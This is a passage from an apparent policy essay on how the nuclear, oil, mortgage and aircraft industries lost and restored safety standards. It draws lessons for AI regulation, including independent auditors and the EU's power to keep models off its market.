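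Peer inspection would be difficult for the same reason. Concern about trade secrets was one of the obstacles to copying INPO in the oil industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would probably learn trade secrets as well as safety lessons. Independent evaluators are a better choice. The two researchers who attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in 2026 had three weeks of deep access, a week more than an INPO team spends on site, but OpenAI's rivals were not required to give anyone similar access.

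AI companies could still copy INPO's meeting. If an independent body graded each developer and read the grades to all the chief executives, a careful company would learn whether its rivals were being careful too, and nobody would have to reveal how a model works. INPO's experience suggests that grades can affect behaviour even if the public never sees them. But the regulator would have to hear about the worst cases, as the NRC did.

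The body that sets an industry's safety standards shouldn't also lobby for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute did both for oil, and industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's safety standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. The six companies in the AI accord plan to develop shared standards at regular meetings, and they also have strong views on legislation. They could easily settle on standards that all of them can meet without much effort.

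Insurance might be easier to copy, since higher premiums would give a developer a reason to fix its problems before a regulator stepped in. But the nuclear insurer covers damage to the owners' own plants, which they want to avoid anyway. Much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders, and an insurer would charge for that risk only if courts were likely to make developers pay for the harm.

Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for AI than they were for nuclear power. American utilities could spend more on safety without losing customers to a reactor in France, and every reactor in the United States needed the NRC's permission to run. But a Chinese developer outside the accord can offer its model to American customers online while the six signatories are still testing theirs. Nuclear operators can review each other's plants across borders through the World Association of Nuclear Operators,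 INPO's international counterpart, but a national regulator can close plants only in its own country.

Even that power would do little about models that people can download. Philadelphia Electric couldn't run its reactors once the NRC had closed them, but anyone who had copied the old version of Stable Diffusion could keep using it after Runway took it down. The inspection of a downloadable model therefore has to happen before release, because a regulator can't shut down the copies people already have.

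## Standards restored by law: mortgage lending and aircraft certification

Congress wrote new standards for mortgage lending and aircraft certification into law, whereas chemical companies and nuclear operators mostly tried to raise standards from inside their industries. Congress acted on mortgages in 2010, after a housing crash, and on aircraft in December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

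### How new lenders loosened old ones

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak or short credit history. These loans grew from 9% of new American mortgages in 2000 to 20% in 2006. Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, examined whether competition had made lenders less careful. They used tens of millions of loan applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006, and measured standards mainly by the share of applications that lenders denied.

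Lenders might deny fewer people simply because applicants have become safer. The study therefore controlled for local incomes, unemployment, house prices and the number of applications, and for permanent differences between areas and nationwide changes each year. In a second test, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues modelled lenders' decisions in 2000, then measured how far later denial rates departed from the model's predictions. The results were similar, although the data didn't include credit scores.

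Subprime lenders denied about half of all applications. When the number of competing lenders in an area rose by one standard deviation, or about 65%, their denial rate fell by 3 percentage points. The number of competitors made no significant difference to the denial rate of prime lenders, who serve safer borrowers.

Established subprime lenders also denied fewer applicants where newcomers had won a larger share of the market. The newcomers paid an average of 2.7% on their own debts, compared with 2.9% for established lenders. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that local lenders were "forced" to cut their standards to keep up. An area's earlier denial rate was almost unrelated to later entry, which suggests that newcomers were not simply choosing areas where standards were already falling.

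However, when the study pooled prime and subprime lenders, more entry was associated with higher denial rates at established firms. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues explain that with more competitors, each lender sees more applicants whom others have rejected. The mix of lenders could also have changed. Subprime lenders denied a far larger share of applicants than prime lenders did, so the pooled rate could rise as subprime lending grew, even if both groups became more lenient.

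Lenders can also loosen their standards without copying anyone. They normally screen applicants partly because rivals may have turned some of them down for good reason. In a boom, many applicants are new to the market and no one has rejected them yet, so careful screening is less worthwhile. The published version of the study (Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, 2012) puts more weight on demand. Its abstract links looser standards to growth in loan applications and doesn't mention new lenders. Competition from newcomers was therefore probably one cause among several. Another was that lenders could sell their loans to investors. Denial rates were lower where lenders sold more of their loans within a year.

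On average, 3.6% of mortgages made between 2000 and 2004 fell at least 60 days behind on payments within two years. For loans made in 2007, the figure was 14.4%, according to the *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that wrote the new mortgage rule. House prices fell by an average of 33% from their 2006 peak.

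Investors then pulled out of the market for mortgage-backed securities. Loans with the riskiest features, such as low initial payments that later jumped or little proof of income, had largely disappeared before the new rule existed. So the crash had already tightened lending in practice, and the law mainly served to keep lenders from loosening their standards again in the next boom.

### Making lenders liable

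The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to determine, reasonably and in good faith, that a borrower can repay a home loan before they make it. The CFPB's rule, which took effect in January 2014, requires lenders to consider eight factors, including income, employment, debts and credit history, and to check them against reliable records.

If a lender skips this step, the borrower can sue within three years and can raise the violation as a defence against foreclosure at any time. The CFPB estimated that borrowers would win almost $30,000 on average if they sued within the three years, and more than $50,000 if they were facing foreclosure. The lender would also have to pay both sides' legal costs.

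Before the crash, a lender could sell a bad loan and pass on most of the risk to people who knew less about the borrower. Now investors who buy a loan bear the cost if the paperwork turns out to be inadequate, so they have a reason to refuse loans from careless lenders.

"Reasonable" is a vague standard, and a lender can't be sure in advance that a court will agree with its judgment. Congress therefore created a category of safer loans, called qualified mortgages. If a loan qualifies and its interest rate isn't unusually high, the law treats the lender as having met the duty, and a borrower's claim to the contrary will fail. Under the 2014 rule, a loan generally qualified only if the borrower's total monthly debt payments were no more than 43% of monthly income. Lenders could still make loans above that limit, but without this protection.

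The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar purpose, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, whereas making a qualified mortgage usually is. Lenders valued that certainty highly, as the effect of the 43% limit showed.

### What the 43% limit did

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020) measured this effect by comparing jumbo loans, which are too large for the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, with smaller loans, most of which were exempt from the limit.

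The researchers estimated what the jumbo market would have looked like without the rule by taking the distribution of jumbo loans by debt level before 2014 and adjusting it for changes among the exempt loans. They then compared this estimate with the loans lenders actually made. Extra loans at or just below 43% were probably ones that borrowers or lenders had shrunk to fit. The rest of the shortfall above 43% represented loans that were never made.

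The rule eliminated 15% of the market for jumbo loans above the limit in its first year, and another 20% of those loans moved below the limit. Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. DeFusco and colleagues calculated in a 2019 draft that this adds $1,700–2,600 in interest over five years for the average borrower.

Such a small price increase should have put off far fewer borrowers, so lenders must have withdrawn from the market. The decline was steepest among lenders that relied on brokers or other outsiders to collect borrowers' documents. These lenders had less control over the paperwork they would need to defend in court.

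As of January 2019, no borrower had sued under the rule. Responsible Care's threat of expulsion also went unused and seems to have deterred nobody, but the industry's own association controlled that penalty. Under the mortgage rule, borrowers can sue themselves, and a borrower about to lose a home has a strong reason to use any available defence.

The CFPB found a larger drop in data from nine large lenders. Among home buyers with debt-to-income ratios above 43% and no exemption, the rule displaced 63–70% of the applications that these lenders would otherwise have approved in 2014–2016. Some of these buyers may have borrowed elsewhere, which would help explain why DeFusco and colleagues found a smaller effect across the market.

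But the lenders also turned away people who could pay. Approval rates fell at every level of income and credit score, and late payments on the remaining unprotected high-debt loans stayed at 0.6%. The CFPB concluded that the lenders were probably trying to avoid lawsuits more than bad borrowers. Late payments on comparable exempt loans rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, so the unprotected loans did improve relative to them.

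The limit would also have done little to prevent the crash. Of the loans made in 2007, 24% were in default after five years, and DeFusco and colleagues estimated that applying the limit to the whole market would have lowered that share by about 0.2 percentage points. Among jumbo loans made before the crash, those above the 43% limit performed about as well as those just below it.

That is a poor result for the 43% limit, but not necessarily for the whole rule. About 50–60% of the 2005–2007 mortgages that went into foreclosure within two years had features that the rule restricts or excludes from qualified mortgages, such as missing proof of income. If lenders had been unable to offer those loans in 2006, the benefit might have been much larger. Nobody can measure that benefit in data from 2014, because lenders had already stopped making most of those loans.

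### The exemption for government-backed loans

The CFPB worried that a strict rule would severely restrict credit while the housing market was still recovering. It therefore let loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy count as qualified mortgages even if the borrower's debt payments exceeded 43% of income. Other agencies had similar rules for the loans they insured. These loans still couldn't have features such as interest-only payments, but the 43% limit applied mainly to jumbo loans, which were only about 5% of the market in 2014.

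The exemption for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was temporary, and the CFPB expected the two companies' share of the market to shrink, but it didn't. By 2018, about 957,000 loans, or 16% of new mortgages, relied on the exemption to exceed the debt limit, according to the CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020). Ending the exemption while keeping the limit would have made many of these loans more expensive or impossible to get.

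In December 2020 the CFPB instead removed the debt limit for everyone and replaced it with a limit on price.

| Condition for an ordinary qualified mortgage | 2014 rule | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | At most 43% of income | No fixed limit |
| Annual cost of the loan | No fixed limit | Less than 2.25 points above the average prime rate, with higher limits for some loans |
| Income and debts | Lender must verify them under detailed federal standards | Lender must verify them, with more choice of method |
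| Interest-only payments, growing balances and terms over 30 years | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The price limit is a sensible way to include borrowers with high debts but otherwise good finances, since lenders usually charge risky borrowers more. It is less reliable in a boom, when competition can lead lenders to undercharge for risk, making a dangerous loan cheap enough to qualify. A fixed debt limit doesn't move with the market, though it may exclude more people who could have repaid.

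The temporary exemption expired in October 2022, almost nine years after the rule took effect. In March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), telling the CFPB to consider easing the repayment rules for banks with less than $100 billion in assets. The order also asks regulators to consider discouraging fines unless a violation is wilful, knowing or reckless. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) reports that the agency planned to start early work on the repayment rule in August.

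The order argues that post-crash rules drove community banks out of mortgage lending and made it harder for some creditworthy people to borrow. The evidence from the nine large lenders supports the claim about borrowers. It is harder to blame the repayment rule for driving out community banks, because the rule gives small lenders more room to make high-debt loans if they keep them. In 2019 the CFPB found no sign that the rule was constraining these lenders.

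### How Boeing's employees came to certify its aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that Congress encouraged the agency to delegate this authority to employees of the manufacturers and their consultants. The manufacturer gets an authorisation with a manual that lists the functions it may perform, and a unit of its staff carries them out on the FAA's behalf.

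The practical case for this arrangement is that a manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and a government agency would struggle to employ enough specialists to repeat all their work. But these engineers work for a company that wants its aircraft approved quickly, so the arrangement depends on the FAA choosing and supervising them well.

The law made such supervision harder. It required the FAA, with exceptions, to "delegate fully" the functions in a manufacturer's manual, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Congress had therefore helped loosen the standard by making the manufacturers' role in certification the norm.

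Boeing had a reason to hurry because its European rival Airbus was selling the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of an established jet, to the airlines that bought Boeing's 737. Boeing responded by updating the 737 as the 737 MAX instead of designing a new aircraft. An update is quicker to bring to market, and the less it differs from the old aircraft, the less airlines have to spend on retraining their pilots.

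This case fits the idea of a ratchet less well than subprime lending does. Airbus put pressure on Boeing by offering a better product, not by lowering a safety standard that Boeing then had to match. There are also too few large aircraft manufacturers for a study like the one of 387 local mortgage markets. Still, commercial pressure and weak checks are dangerous together even if no rival is lowering its safety standards.

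Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* attributes two 737 MAX crashes, at Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, to a flawed automated flight control system. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after the second crash. Congressional investigators found that weak FAA oversight and the agency's overly close relationship with Boeing had allowed the 737 MAX to be certified.

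The grounding lasted about 20 months. This was far more serious for Boeing than an ordinary fine, because airlines couldn't fly the aircraft they had bought and had little reason to accept more. It also allowed time to correct the design before more passengers flew on it. The FAA already had the power to ground an aircraft but used it only after 346 people had died, so Congress needed to improve the checks that come before an aircraft enters service.

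### The reform of December 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act passed as part of a large spending bill, shortly after the grounding had ended. It kept delegation but placed tighter limits on it. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* and Travel Weekly describe the main changes:

- The FAA must directly approve the employees who do certification work for a manufacturer.
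- It can't delegate the review and approval of key safety design features.
- Manufacturers must adopt safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and reducing hazards.
- Employees get whistleblower protection, and people who interfere with certifiers face penalties.
- Independent experts must review Boeing's safety culture.
- The FAA gets authority to spend more than $75 million on strengthening its technical and engineering staff.

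The Act also removed the FAA's duty to delegate fully and gave the agency more control over who does certification work. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, called the law "a major step" in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee. He said victims' families had worked to end "excessive delegation".

AI regulators could borrow the practice of approving individual employees. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each AI company hires its own auditor, so auditors have a reason to keep their client happy. If a public body had to approve the auditors and could remove them, a company couldn't simply replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The companies could still pay for the work, as Boeing pays the employees who certify its aircraft.

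The Act's effect on aircraft safety is difficult to measure. Fatal crashes of large airliners are so rare that a few years without one would prove little, and there is no obvious comparison group because the Act applies to the whole industry. Better measures would be how often FAA staff reject a manufacturer's analysis or how many design problems they find before certification.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had built the aircraft incorrectly, whereas the 2020 reform mainly changed how the FAA approves designs. The accident therefore shows that Boeing could comply with a reformed approval process and still deliver an unsafe aircraft, but not that the new certification rules failed.

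The FAA responded by capping production of the 737 MAX. A cap suits this kind of problem because it stops a manufacturer from making up for poor work by building faster. It also reduces the company's sales until it is lifted, which gives managers a more lasting reason to fix the factory than a one-time fine would. The FAA has returned some delegated powers to Boeing since 2025. That may be reasonable if Boeing has improved, but it means the company is again doing more of the checking itself.

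### Stopping the product

Both laws bound companies that would not have adopted the standards voluntarily. Mortgage lenders had to check borrowers' incomes whether or not they would have pledged to do so, and Boeing could not sell a new airliner in the United States without certification, even if it disagreed with the FAA's standards.

The authorities could also stop the product itself. The FAA can ground an aircraft or refuse to certify it. The law prohibits lenders from making a mortgage without checking that the borrower can repay, and the CFPB can act against lenders that systematically break this rule, but nobody approves each mortgage in advance. The EU's power to keep an AI model off its market is closer to the FAA's.

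Congress acted only after disasters had made the existing standards hard to defend, so its new rules came too late to protect the passengers on the two flights or the people who had already lost their homes.

The exemptions were needed to get a workable rule, and some were sensible. A sudden debt limit on the entire mortgage market might have hurt many people who could repay. But people who benefit from a temporary exemption can become supporters of keeping it. Once hundreds of thousands of loans a year depended on the mortgage exemption, the CFPB found it easier to change the debt limit than to enforce it.

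The most durable parts of the mortgage reform are those Congress wrote into statute. The CFPB could remove the 43% limit, which it had chosen itself, but not the duty to check whether a borrower can repay. President Trump's 2026 order can only ask the agency to consider applying that duty more gently, within the law. Congress had not written Biden's reporting duty for AI developers into statute, and Trump revoked it.
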